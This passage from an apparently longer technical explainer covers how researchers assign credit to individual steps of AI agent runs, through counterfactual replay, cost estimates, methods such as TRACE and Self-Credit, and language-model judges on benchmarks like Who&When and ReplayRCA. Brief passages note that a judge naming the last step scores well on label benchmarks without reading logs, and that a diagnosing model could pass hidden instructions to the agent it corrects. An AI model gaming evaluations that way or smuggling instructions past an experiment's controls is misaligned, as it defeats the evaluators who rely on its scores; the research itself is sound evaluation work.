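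The result depends heavily on those later adjustments. Suppose the evaluator changes only one step of the invoice run and leaves the rest as they were. Step 18, where the agent deletes the function, is then the only decisive error. Correcting it helps because the agent fixed the rounding at step 21, but correcting step 6 doesn't help because the agent still deletes the function.

Now suppose the evaluator corrects step 6 and whatever goes wrong after it. The run then succeeds, because the evaluator has also corrected the deletion. Step 6 therefore counts as the decisive error, even though the agent had repaired it.

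If the definition allows later mistakes to be corrected too, it makes the earliest mistake decisive in almost every run. The exceptions are runs that were already certain to fail, for example because the task was impossible. The definition therefore does little to distinguish the mistake that mattered from one that happened to come first.

Human judgement also affects the labels. Zhang and colleagues write that when several agents made mistakes, their annotators had to choose the most severe mistake, and that severity can be subjective. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *Diagnosing with Insights* that the resulting labels typically mark the first potential mistake, which a capable agent may later repair. They instead choose the failure whose later effects best explain the result.

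*CORRECT* (2025) drops the later adjustments and replaces only one step. This version can distinguish step 6 from step 18, but it doesn't work when a run has two errors that are each enough to make it fail. Suppose the agent deletes the function at step 18 and also gets the rounding wrong at step 21. The tests still fail if only one of these errors is corrected, so neither step counts as decisive.

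In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) correct one action and let the agents carry on from there. Because the agent's behaviour is partly random, one successful rerun doesn't show that the correction worked. In the invoice example, an agent that keeps the function might also get the rounding right the second time, and starting again without correcting anything would succeed 70% of the time. The evaluator needs to know how much the correction raised the chance of success.

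### When a failure has more than one cause

To decide whether a person caused a harm, courts often ask whether it would have happened "but for" that person's action. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains that this test misses some things people would call causes. If two people each start a fire big enough to burn down a house, the house would still have burned down with only one of the fires, so the test counts neither person's action as a cause.

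The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that allows a group of events to be the cause. In Halpern's modified version, a group is the cause if changing all of its events would have prevented the result, possibly with some other facts held as they were, and changing only some of them would not have. In the invoice run with two sufficient errors, the cause is the deletion and the wrong rounding together.

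*AUDITA* (2026) applies this definition to systems of several agents, along with a degree of responsibility that Hana Chockler and Halpern devised. In simple cases, an error's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the smallest number of corrections, including its own, that would prevent the failure. Another measure, the Shapley value, is how much correcting an error adds, averaged over every possible order of correcting the errors. Shah uses Shapley values to divide credit between steps that interact.

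These measures give different results for two kinds of joint failure. In the first, either the deletion or the wrong rounding is enough on its own to fail the tests. In the second, the agent deletes both the function and its backup copy, and the program fails only because both are gone.

| | Either error is enough | Failure requires both errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting one error | The run still fails | The run succeeds |
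| Decisive errors, changing one step only | None | Both |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The Shapley values are convenient because they add up to the total effect, but here they don't show how many errors the developer must prevent. In the first case the developer must prevent both, and in the second preventing either is enough. The degrees of responsibility show this difference, but they can't be read as shares of the blame, since they add up to 2 in the second case.

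Benchmarks usually require a single answer, even when a failure has several causes. *SIRCA* (2026) presents a method that can return several root causes, and it includes an optional stage that picks one only to meet this requirement. When any of several corrections would have made a run succeed, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) chooses among them using principles of responsibility set in advance. The choice of a single step is therefore partly a convention, and two careful evaluators can disagree even if both have read the run correctly.

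### What an experiment can establish

Zhang's survey contains two mathematical results about when anyone can measure a step's credit. The first concerns experiments in which the evaluator restores the exact state before the step, then runs the task onward many times with the original action and many times with an alternative. Both sets of runs must continue under the same rules, including the same agent, step limit and verifier. The difference in average reward is then an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one action over the other.

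The result follows the same logic as a randomised medical trial, so it is unsurprising. It is mainly useful for showing that a step's credit has no single value until the evaluator specifies the alternative to that step and what happens afterwards.

Suppose that at step 6 of the invoice run, the agent edits the right file two times in three, which gives it a 90% chance of success, and the wrong file one time in three, which leaves it with 30%. Its overall chance before the choice is 70%. Editing the wrong file therefore lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points compared with the agent's average choice, and by 60 compared with editing the right file. If a programmer who always spots wrong edits takes over at step 7, the mistake may lower the chance of success by almost nothing. All three answers are correct, but the first two use different baselines and the third assumes that someone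 else finishes the run.

The experiment also measures an average. It can show that the wrong edit reduced the chance of success from 70% to 30%, but not that this particular run would have passed without that edit. Even with the right edit, one run in ten would fail.

### Why the log may not be enough

Zhang's second result shows that without such an experiment, it may be impossible to tell from a log even whether an action helped or hurt. The proof uses a hidden variable, which can be pictured as a setting on the agent's computer that is on in half the runs and that the log doesn't record.

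Suppose an agent must convert a file and can use command A or command B. A setting that the log doesn't record makes it choose A when the setting is on and B when it is off. The evaluator sees the same history before the choice in every run, followed by A half the time and B half the time, and every run passes.

Two different explanations fit this record:

- A always works, but B works only when the setting is off. If the evaluator forced the agent to use one command in every run, A would succeed 100% of the time and B 50%.
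- B always works, but A works only when the setting is on. B would then succeed 100% of the time and A 50%.

Choosing A over B adds 50 percentage points under the first explanation and subtracts 50 under the second. Both explanations produce identical logs, so no one can tell which is true from logs alone, however many there are. An evaluator could settle the question by turning the setting on and making the agent use B, which would fail under the first explanation and succeed under the second.

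The example is extreme because the hidden setting completely determines the agent's choice. It proves that logs can be inadequate, but it doesn't prove that they usually are. Zhang allows that evaluators can sometimes learn about causes by comparing logs. The logs must record everything that affects both the choice and the result, and the agent must sometimes take each action in the same situation. In this example, logging the computer's settings would meet the first condition but not the second, because the agent never uses B with the setting on.

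### Does one long answer have the same problem?

One objection is that these problems are not specific to agents. A language model solving a hard mathematics problem may write thousands of words of reasoning and receive a single mark for the final answer. It can make a mistake at line 12, correct it at line 20 and make another at line 35 that leads to a wrong answer. It can also make two mistakes that are each enough to make the answer wrong. The definitions of credit have the same problems here as they do for the coding agent.

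The objection is also right about length. Zhang's survey lists 20 to 100 reasoning steps for a competition mathematics problem and 20 to more than 100 turns for a software repair on SWE-bench. The number of decisions is therefore similar, although the agent processes far more tokens (at least 100,000, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 or more). The survey estimates in one passage that the training signal for each action is roughly 100 times worse in a 100-turn run than in a single answer, but it later concludes, more safely, that no such multiplier based on length alone holds in general.

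The important difference between a single answer and an agent run is where the state is. For a single answer, the text so far and the model's settings largely determine what can happen next, so an evaluator can cut the answer off after line 11 and have the same model continue from that text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) tested whether restarting from the text loses anything. Six models each generated 30 tokens in two ways, once using their stored internal calculations and once rereading all the text before each token. The results were identical.

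Matteson (2026) found in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* that giving text back to a model on standard software does not always match an exact repeat of the run. Tiny rounding differences can change the next token when two candidates are almost equally likely. At such points, giving the text back changed the estimated credit 14 to 28 percentage points more often than an exact repeat did. Averages over many tokens were largely unaffected, which is reassuring for training, but an evaluator could select different tokens as important. The differences disappeared when the software fixed the order of the calculations, so this problem has a known fix for single answers.

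Giving an agent its old text doesn't restore a deleted file or return a website to how it looked yesterday. Zhang uses six diagnostics to describe what can go wrong when assigning credit.

| Diagnostic | Single written answer | Agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Transition non-closure: the same text can lead to different results | Mostly limited to the model's own randomness | Results also depend on files, servers and other people |
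| Partial observability: the record omits part of the state | Minor if the record includes all the model's reasoning | Common, as with files the agent never opened |
| Limited replay | The evaluator can restart from any line | The evaluator needs a saved copy of the environment |
| Heterogeneous actions | Every action adds text | Actions include searching, editing and sending messages |
| Weak local verifiability: nobody can easily check one step | Often checkable in mathematics, less so in an essay | Often uncheckable until later steps |
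| Agent coupling: one agent's action changes what another does | Absent | Present when several agents work together |

Transition non-closure, partial observability and limited replay all arise because part of the state lies outside the text. For an evaluator who has only the log, this makes agents different in kind from single language models, but it matters less for one who can save and restore the whole environment. If the coding agent works on an isolated computer, the evaluator can copy its disk and memory before step 18 and restart from there. Oh and colleagues point out that some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. An evaluator can replace the recipient with a simulated one, but then the experiment measures credit in the simulation.

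Choosing an alternative to compare a step with is harder when an agent takes different kinds of action. A line of algebra is naturally compared with another line of algebra, but a message to a customer could be compared with a different message, no message or another look at the code. Each comparison would give the message a different amount of credit. V still puts all these actions on one scale, the chance of success.

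An agent's individual steps are harder to check than a single language model's, but the difference is one of degree. A single-answer task such as writing an essay has few checkable steps, and some agent steps, such as running a calculation, are easy to check. Coupling between agents doesn't apply to the lone coding agent.

The boundaries are also less sharp than they appear in the table. For Zhang's survey, two researchers independently used the diagnostics to judge which problems the method in each of 42 credit assignment papers addressed. They agreed on 88.5% of judgements overall, but for partial observability they agreed on only 33 of the 42 papers. A single answer can also have hidden state. If a provider conceals the model's reasoning, an outside evaluator can't restore what the model had written before it answered.

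## Measuring a step's contribution by running the task again from that point

An evaluator who can save and restore an agent's environment can measure a step's credit by experiment. In the failed invoice run, the agent deleted a needed function at step 18. To find out how much this mattered, the evaluator would:

1. restore the files, running programs and conversation to their state just before step 18;
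2. let the agent continue from there K times, choosing afresh each time, and count the successes;
3. do the same from the state just after step 18; and
4. subtract the first success rate from the second.

If 7 of 10 continuations succeed when started just before the deletion at step 18, and 1 of 10 succeeds when started just after it, the step's estimated credit is 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. The two starting points differ only by that step, so the difference in success rates estimates its effect.

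The continuations from before step 18 let the agent choose again, so they compare the deletion with what the agent usually does there. Shah uses this kind of comparison. An evaluator can also carry out a specific substitute action and continue from there. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this to test how well AI models diagnose failures. A model reads the log of a failed run, then names one step and a replacement for it. Software resets the environment, performs the replacement and lets the agent finish alone several times. The model's score is the share of these continuations that succeed. The software removes free-text explanations from the replacement so that the model can't pass instructions to the agent.

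The evaluator also has to decide how many steps the agent may still take. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gives each continuation only the steps left in the original budget. An agent that has wasted 30 of its 40 steps may be unlikely to succeed simply because it has only 10 left. The researchers repeat some continuations with the full budget to separate this effect from damage to the work itself.

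### The arithmetic for a 40-step run

The state after one step is the state before the next, so measuring every step of a 40-step run requires continuations from 40 states. If the number of tokens processed grows with the square of a run's length, because the model rereads the growing record at each step, a continuation from the halfway point processes three-quarters as many tokens as a complete run. The average over all starting points is two-thirds. With K = 10 continuations from each state, the 400 continuations process as many tokens as about 267 complete runs (400 × 2/3).

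Even then, the estimates are rough. If the chance of success is p both before and after a step, the standard error of the estimated credit (the typical size of its random error) is √(2p(1 − p)/K). In the table, p is 50%, and the last column uses the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost of $1.84 a run.

| Continuations from each state (K) | Standard error of a step's credit | Cost in complete runs | Cost in dollars |
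|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | about 267 | about $490 |
| 50 | 0.10 | about 1,330 | about $2,450 |
| 200 | 0.05 | about 5,300 | about $9,800 |

These costs are for analysing one run. With K = 10, the evaluator could easily blame a harmless step. Even if none of the 40 steps changed the agent's chance of success, at least one would probably appear to lower it by 0.5 or more.

An evaluator who already suspects one step can use much less computation by measuring only that step. Measuring step 18 with K = 200 takes 400 continuations, which use about as much computation as 320 complete runs. An evaluator who doesn't suspect a particular step could test the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half seems to contain the damage, and keep halving until one step is left. This requires testing only five or six states, but it can identify the wrong step when agents repair their mistakes.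 In the invoice run, V was 0.30 after step 10, well below its starting value of 0.70. The search could therefore settle on the wrong edit at step 6, which the agent undid at step 11, and miss the deletion at step 18.

*Executable Prefix Values* limits the number of continuations by running eight from each chosen point and adding more only where they are needed. To find the point after which the agent had almost no chance of success, it starts from the first point where all eight failed and runs up to 24, until there is 95% confidence that the chance of success is below 15%. Eight failures out of eight aren't enough, because the chance could still be as high as 25%. Twenty-four failures out of 24 lower that limit to 10%. The whole procedure takes an average of 331 continuations per run.

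The same experiment is cheap for a single written answer. Matteson tested thousands of decision points in answers to school mathematics problems, mostly with 4 to 16 continuations per option, for less than $10 of computing in total. An agent's continuations cost more because they are longer and use tools, and restoring the agent's environment is a separate problem.

### Three things called replay

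Zhang recommends distinguishing three operations. Re-feeding gives the model the text of the run so far to read again from the beginning. Resuming reloads the internal calculations the model stored when it first reached that point. Restoring resets the environment, such as the files and programs the agent was using. An agent experiment needs to restore the environment and either re-feed or resume the model.

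Restoring only part of an environment can bias the result. Some coding harnesses undo an agent's edits with Git, which tracks versions of files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that this leaves running programs unchanged. If the invoice program was running when the evaluator restored the deleted function to its file, the copy in memory might still lack the function. The tests would then fail, and the evaluator would underestimate the agent's chance of success before step 18.

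A snapshot of the whole virtual computer avoids this mismatch. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a service that saves files and memory together and can start several new computers from one snapshot, which is convenient for running K continuations. But the snapshot covers only that computer, so restoring it can't reverse a sent email or a change on another company's server.

Live websites and services also change on their own. Zhang notes that a page may load differently because its owner is testing two designs, and a service may limit requests. Success rates measured on Monday and Tuesday could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the step.

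Repeating actions that affect the outside world can also do harm. *ACRFence* (2026) found that agents restored to an earlier point produce tool calls that differ from the originals, so software that detects duplicates may miss them. An evaluator who runs ten continuations from just before a payment could therefore cause ten more payments, unless they simulate the payment service.

Restoring an earlier point is even harder when the run involves other people. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes experiments that change one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and then reuse the user's recorded messages. The comparison is clean because the user's side stays the same, but a real user might have answered the new reply differently or ended the conversation.

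### Why identical continuations are needed

Two continuations can differ even when the starting point is restored perfectly. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the noise floor, which is how much repeated measurements differ when nothing has changed. A difference in results between a step and its substitute is informative only if it exceeds this noise floor.

Matteson measured how much estimates of a token's effect vary between identical runs by sending the same requests to a model twice, with the same random seeds and the original internal state. Across the tests on standard software, the two estimates disagreed about whether a token helped, hurt or made no difference in 9–23% of cases. In the main test, identical repeats disagreed in 15% of cases, and re-feeding the text raised this to 34%. Without the repeats, the whole 34% might have looked like the effect of re-feeding. Most disagreements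 were about whether a token had any effect. Only about 4% of estimates changed from helpful to harmful or the reverse after re-feeding, and 1% did after an identical repeat.

Agent experiments have another source of noise, since the agent can make different choices in each continuation. *MASIF* (2026) shows how misleading this can be. Its researchers took runs by multi-agent systems, restored the state at a step they had identified as faulty, and continued with the original step and, separately, with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

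In one of the seven configurations, which used mathematics problems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when the researchers kept the faulty step and ran the task again from there. Correcting the step brought no clear additional benefit. Many of the original runs had probably been unlucky, but an evaluator who tried only the correction might have concluded that it rescued around 40% of the failures. In four of the other configurations, correcting the step rescued substantially more runs than keeping it.

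### What researchers have spent on continuations

Most published figures for the computation this takes come from training, where researchers use continuations to decide which actions to reinforce. VinePPO is a training method that estimates the value of a state by letting the model continue from it many times. In *ASCT*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted VinePPO to an agent that answers questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage. They compared it with their own method, which tries the available actions at each state and follows each one to the end of the run.

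The agent, based on the small model Qwen3-4B, chose how to phrase a search, which search method to use, whether to search again and which passages to keep. It made about nine decisions per question. At each decision, both methods ran 12 trials to the end of the task. Over 2,000 questions and three rounds of training, VinePPO used 388 million tokens on these trials, and the best version of Li and colleagues' method used 193 million. That is about 65,000 and 32,000 tokens per question in each round.

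The new method used fewer tokens because it chose the later actions in each continuation by a fixed search rule, rather than having the agent choose them. VinePPO used 251 million tokens on having the agent make those choices. It used another 137 million on searching, reading and answering, compared with 193 million for the new method. When Li and colleagues tested a version that did have the agent choose, it used 495 million tokens.

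Agents trained with the fixed rule scored higher than those trained with VinePPO. But using the rule for evaluation changes what the experiment measures, because a step's credit depends on what continues the run. A rule might recover from mistakes that the agent wouldn't, or fail where the agent would succeed.

Twelve trials were also too few for some decisions. Li and colleagues evaluated the same states twice, at a point where the agent had to choose among five search methods. With 12 ordinary random trials split among the methods, the two evaluations agreed only 63% of the time on whether a method was better or worse than the agent's average choice. With 48 trials, they agreed 83% of the time. These percentages are imprecise because the check used only two questions. For decisions with two options, the ranking from 12 trials matched that of a much larger reference test about 98% of the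 time.

In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) reduced the amount of rerunning by testing only two states per run, with four short continuations from each. They used the results to train a small estimator that predicts the values of the other states. Their tasks were household chores, shopping and science experiments in simulated environments, which are easy to restore to an earlier state. Training still required 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as the method they compared it with, though it took only 1.25 times as long. Eight continuations per run are practical in a simulator, but most of the resulting step scores are predictions.

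In *PBSD*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider rerunning a task from an intermediate point too computationally demanding for runs with many tool calls and long contexts. They instead compare how likely the model is to take each action with and without being shown the correct answer.

### TRACE: does a step make the answer easier to predict?

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also avoids continuations by using the known answer to a question. It keeps an unchanged copy of the model from before training. After each tool call, it gives this copy the record so far and calculates how likely the copy would be to write the correct answer. If a search result makes that answer much more likely, the step that produced the result gets credit.

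The calculation starts with the average natural logarithm of the probability of each token in the answer. This number is negative, and it gets closer to zero as the answer becomes more likely. Reversing its sign and adding 0.1 gives a distance from the answer, d. A step's credit is

log(d before the step / d after the step).

Suppose the agent has to find the town where an engineer was born. The table shows the first three steps of a longer run.

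| Step | Typical probability of each answer token afterwards | d before | d after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the engineer and gets a list of links | 0.7% | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.02 |
| Opens a page that names the town | 41% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.61 |
| Repeats the search | 41% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The first search gets almost no credit, although the agent needed it to find the page. TRACE therefore gives each step a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two steps, with weights in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.64. This raises the search's credit to 0.54. The averaging would also credit a useless step that came just before the agent opened the page. Training combines these scores with the result of the whole run.

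The method adds only one scoring pass over the record, so it takes far less compute than running continuations. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents, it raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3 model from 7.2% to 35.6%, compared with 30.0% for training on final results alone. Most of these comparisons used a single training run, so small differences between versions of the method may be due to chance.

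TRACE assumes that a correct answer is known and short, and that the agent becomes more likely to succeed as the unchanged copy assigns that answer a higher probability. The second assumption can fail when a page lists the right town among ten others, because the page may raise the probability of the town's name and still lead the agent to choose the wrong one. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit code repairs or open-ended tasks. The invoice program could have many correct repairs, and the probability of writing one particular repair is weak evidence of whether the agent will find another.

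### Self-Credit: do successful runs share the step?

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own summaries to identify important steps, without needing to calculate the probability of an answer. The agent attempts each question 16 times. When the record of a run gets too long, the agent replaces it with a summary and cites the few steps it considers decisive. It also cites steps at the end of the run.

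The method then looks for similar steps in the other attempts. Two searches match if at least 60% of all the documents they returned, counting each document once, appear in both sets of results. Two page openings match if the agent opened the same document. Each run has an overall credit, positive if it succeeded and negative if it failed, and the method multiplies this by a weight for each cited step:

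- In a successful run, the weight is normally 1.5. It rises to 2.5 if at least two successful runs and no failed runs cite a matching step, and falls to 1 if any failed run cites one.
- In a failed run, the weight is normally 1. It starts at 1.5 if at least two failed runs and no successful runs cite a matching step, and this extra penalty shrinks to nothing during training.

Steps that the agent doesn't cite keep a weight of 1. The weights change the size of a step's credit but never its sign, so, as in GRPO, a harmful step in a successful run still gets positive credit and a useful step in a failed run still gets negative credit. An evaluator couldn't use the final scores to separate helpful steps from harmful ones within a run.

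Comparing runs can also give a useless step a high weight by chance. If 8 of the 16 attempts succeed and exactly two cite the same useless step, there is a 23% chance that both are successful attempts, which is enough to give the step the highest weight. Yin and colleagues also assume that steps contribute independently to the result. They call this an approximation, since an agent can open a document only after a search has found it. The method may give opening the document as much credit as the search, even if the search was the difficult part.

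Self-Credit reached 47.0% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 41.4% for the best competing method. When Yin and colleagues removed the extra penalty for steps shared by failed runs, accuracy fell to 34.9%. The weights help training, but an agent can improve even if many individual scores are wrong.

Yin and colleagues also checked the citations directly by comparing the cited steps with the searches that had found a document containing the answer. They used F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed steps and unnecessary citations. The larger model's citations scored 59.7, compared with 43.1 for citing every step and 32.8 for citing steps at random. This is evidence that the agent can recognise relevant searches, but it doesn't show how much each search raised the chance of success, since another search might have found the same document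 later.

### Checking the cheaper scores

Zhang classifies scores like these as proxies until researchers compare them with real continuations. This comparison can use far fewer continuations per step than diagnosing a single run, because errors average out over many steps. Suppose TRACE gives negative credit to 100 steps from different runs. Running ten continuations from before each step and ten from after it would take about as much computation as 1,330 complete runs if the steps were spread evenly. The average change in the chance of success would have a standard error of about 0.02, so the evaluator could tell whether the marked steps were harmful on average. The estimate for any single step would still have a standard error of 0.22.

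The evaluator should test unmarked steps in the same way, since a method that finds some harmful steps may miss others. The evaluator also has to compare methods on the kind of task the developer cares about, because good results on searches with short answers wouldn't show that a method can find the step that broke an invoice program.

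## Finding the failing step by reading the log

Running continuations from every step of a 40-step run can take as much computation as hundreds of complete runs. Reading the log takes much less. A developer who wants to know why the invoice program still fails can find in the log that the agent deleted a needed function at step 18. Researchers call this failure attribution. A person or a language model reads the log of a failed run and names the step that caused the failure or, if several agents worked together, the agent responsible. Unlike replay, reading the log doesn't test what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so the reader has to judge what caused the failure.

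### How people label failures

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a benchmark that several later studies use. It contains 184 logs of failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems, which had to answer questions by searching the web, reading files or running code. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, and each produced one log of 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 logs have 5 to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents.

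Three specialists in AI agents divided the logs among themselves. For each log, one specialist named the agent and step that caused the failure and gave a reason. They were unsure of 15–30% of their labels, and discussed those until all three agreed. They then checked one another's work. The three spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, or nearly half an hour per log. When an agent had failed to find a fact online, they had to visit the websites to see whether the fact was there.

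A single annotator labeled each log first, and the others saw that label, so these figures don't show how often two people would independently choose the same step. The instructions also required annotators to blame one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

Other researchers use different rules for hard cases. The annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) could label several steps in a run, but treated a first attempt as legitimate exploration. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs the model to pick a single step and to count a repeated flawed strategy against the step that introduced it. If an agent searches the same unhelpful website six times, annotators using the first rule might not label the first search as a failure, while a model following the second would.

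### Three ways to ask a model

A language model that reads a log and names the failing step is called a judge. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of prompting GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to do this:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads the log one step further each time, says whether the latest step contains an error, and stops at the first yes.
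- **Binary search:** the judge says which half of the log contains the most critical mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

On the invoice run, a step-by-step judge would probably stop at the wrong edit in step 6, because it judges that step before reading that the agent later undoes the edit. A false alarm also becomes more likely as the run gets longer. If the judge wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, it has a 42% chance of reaching step 18 without a false alarm, and less than a 1% chance of reaching step 100.

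Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over short and long logs, and over tests in which the judge did and didn't know the correct answer to the original question. The judge was best at naming the agent when it read the log all at once, with 53.5% accuracy, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Its best accuracy at naming the step was 14.2%, which it reached by reading the log step by step, while random guessing averaged about 12%.

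The reported 19% chance of guessing the failing step in short logs looks too high. Those logs average about nine steps and none has fewer than five, so a random guess should be right about 12% of the time. With that lower figure, the step-by-step judge beat chance on both kinds of log, while the all-at-once judge did about as well as chance.

The methods also differ in how many tokens they process. For a log of 40 steps with 1,000 tokens each, an all-at-once judge processes 40,000 tokens, while a step-by-step judge can process up to 820,000 because it rereads the earlier steps each time. The combined method names an agent from the whole log, then examines only that agent's steps. The table shows the results for the long logs.

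| Method | Average tokens per log | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17,106 | 4.4% |
| Binary search | 34,659 | 6.9% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 7.9% |
| Combined | 149,177 | 12.3% |

Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and it was close to zero for all three basic methods on logs of 93 to 130 steps. When Zhang and colleagues also counted answers within five steps of the labeled step as correct, accuracy on the long logs rose to between 34% and 43%. But under this looser rule, a random guess would also often be correct in a log of about 30 steps, because the 11 accepted steps make up roughly a third of the log.

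### Newer judges on the same benchmark

Models have improved considerably since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for five newer commercial models. The short logs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29. The counts in brackets are inferred from the percentages, which fit test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs.

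| Model | Correct step, short logs | Correct step, long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% (32) | 25.0% (7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% (33) | 35.7% (10) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% (27) | 28.6% (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% (29) | 39.3% (11) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% (32) | 35.7% (10) |

Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the long logs by one log, or 3.6 percentage points. A score of 11 out of 28 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 24% to 58%. Newer models exist, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

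The improvement over GPT-4o is still too large to be due to chance. Some of it may come from differences in the test, since the 2025 results covered all 184 logs. The labels have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

Uncertain labels limit how high these scores can go. If another step were an equally good choice in a fifth of the logs, a perfect judge would match about 90% of the labels. Uncertainty of that size would not explain most of the errors, unless the judges and the annotators consistently follow different rules. Opus 5 identified the right agent in 23 of the 28 long logs but the right step in only 10, so in 13 logs it chose the right agent but the wrong step.

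The effect of length is also less clear than it was in 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on long logs, but Opus 4.8 scored only about seven points lower on them, a difference of two logs. The long logs also come from a different system, so length may not be the only reason they are harder.

### Using a model's internal activations

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether small models contain information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers. As a model processes a log, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish activations at labelled failing steps from those at other steps. On a new log, the probe scores every step and picks the one with the highest score.

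Across seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the probes found the labelled step in short logs 37–48% of the time, compared with 11–24% for each model's best prompting method. In long logs, the probes found it 18–29% of the time, compared with 4–18% for prompting. On short logs, a probe on a small Qwen model came close to the accuracy of much stronger commercial models.

The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled logs and the prompted models weren't. A probe can also learn the annotators' habits, such as which kinds of step they usually blame. Its success shows that the activations help predict the label, but not that the model has identified the cause of the failure.

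Zheng and colleagues then tried to get this information into the models' answers. They identified the parts of each model that focused most reliably on the labelled step and strengthened their influence on the parts that write the answer. This raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 14% to 30% on short logs, but only from 7% to 11% on long ones. The change can be applied to a new log without a label, although the researchers used labels to choose which parts to connect.

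Labeling failing steps is expensive, so *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses failed runs in which nobody has marked the failing step. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary. The paper's method, SOAP, finds activation patterns that ordinary steps tend to share and gives a higher error score to steps that fit those patterns poorly.

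On its own, this score often picks a step that is too late. For example, an agent may quietly delete a function, then fill the log with failed tests and error messages. SOAP therefore passes some of the later steps' scores back to the earlier steps they depend on. It estimates this dependence from the model's attention, which measures how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text. Suppose the deletion scores 2.5 and a failed test scores 3.0. The steps that depend on the deletion have a weighted average score of 2.8, and those that depend on the failed test average 1.0. If SOAP adds 0.6 times these averages, the deletion gets 2.5 + 0.6 × 2.8 = 4.18 and ranks above the test, which gets 3.0 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 3.6.

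With the open model Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6% of short logs and 34.5% of long ones, compared with 39.7% and 21.8% for the best prompting method. Passing scores back added about eight percentage points on short logs but only one on long logs, where a run can have more misleading consequences.

SOAP still uses some step labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels on a fifth of the logs to choose its settings, including which patterns to use. Before any scores were passed back, using the strongest patterns instead of the selected ones cut accuracy on short logs from 39% to 13%.

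### Checking the reader against replay

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, and a judge can agree with a label without identifying the cause of the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) therefore argues that claims about causes should come with evidence from an experiment, or from a method that researchers have checked against experiments.

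Few papers on agent failures restore a run partway through and continue it with the same agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders classify 41 papers, and one coder found a single paper that did this while the other found three. Even methods that define the decisive step by what a correction would change often have a model reason about the correction instead of making it and continuing the run.

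*ReplayRCA* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that on existing collections of labelled failures, a judge that always named the last step would be right 67–96% of the time. A judge could therefore score well on those collections without reading the log. The same strategy did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step. It also wouldn't work on the short Who&When logs, where the labelled step is on average the fourth of about nine.

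*ReplayRCA* avoids labels by testing whether a judge's proposed correction makes a failed run succeed. Its 62 failures come from small models doing office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds and recalling products. The logs average 66 steps. The score is the success rate with the correction minus the success rate when the software repeats the agent's original action at the same point, which accounts for lucky recoveries. The highest-scoring of the 13 judges, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between judges were too uncertain to rank them. Making one strong judge always intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

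This is better evidence that reading a log can help repair an agent, but a successful repair doesn't have to happen at the step that caused the failure. In the invoice run, a judge could restore the deleted function just before the agent submits its work at step 25. The run might then pass even though the judge never identified step 18. A judge can also find the right step but propose a poor replacement, which would lower its score.

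Knowing that a run failed may make diagnosis easier too. *ReplayRCA* also had models supervise runs as they happened, with one chance to replace an action before the agent did something irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished failures but the weakest of five live supervisors. It scored 14.5 points lower when supervising runs than when diagnosing the same ones.

Researchers can also create failures whose cause they know. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with 12,326 labelled failures, each made by replaying the start of a run and inserting one error. But an inserted error may be easier to spot than an agent's own, so accuracy on these logs may not carry over to ordinary failures.

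Replays also need to be checked against the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested replay with tools that failed at random, and found that copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another but could differ from the original. When tools failed 20% of the time, this happened for 20 of 24 snapshots, because the snapshots didn't record the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved it, every copy matched the original.

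### Counting kinds of failure

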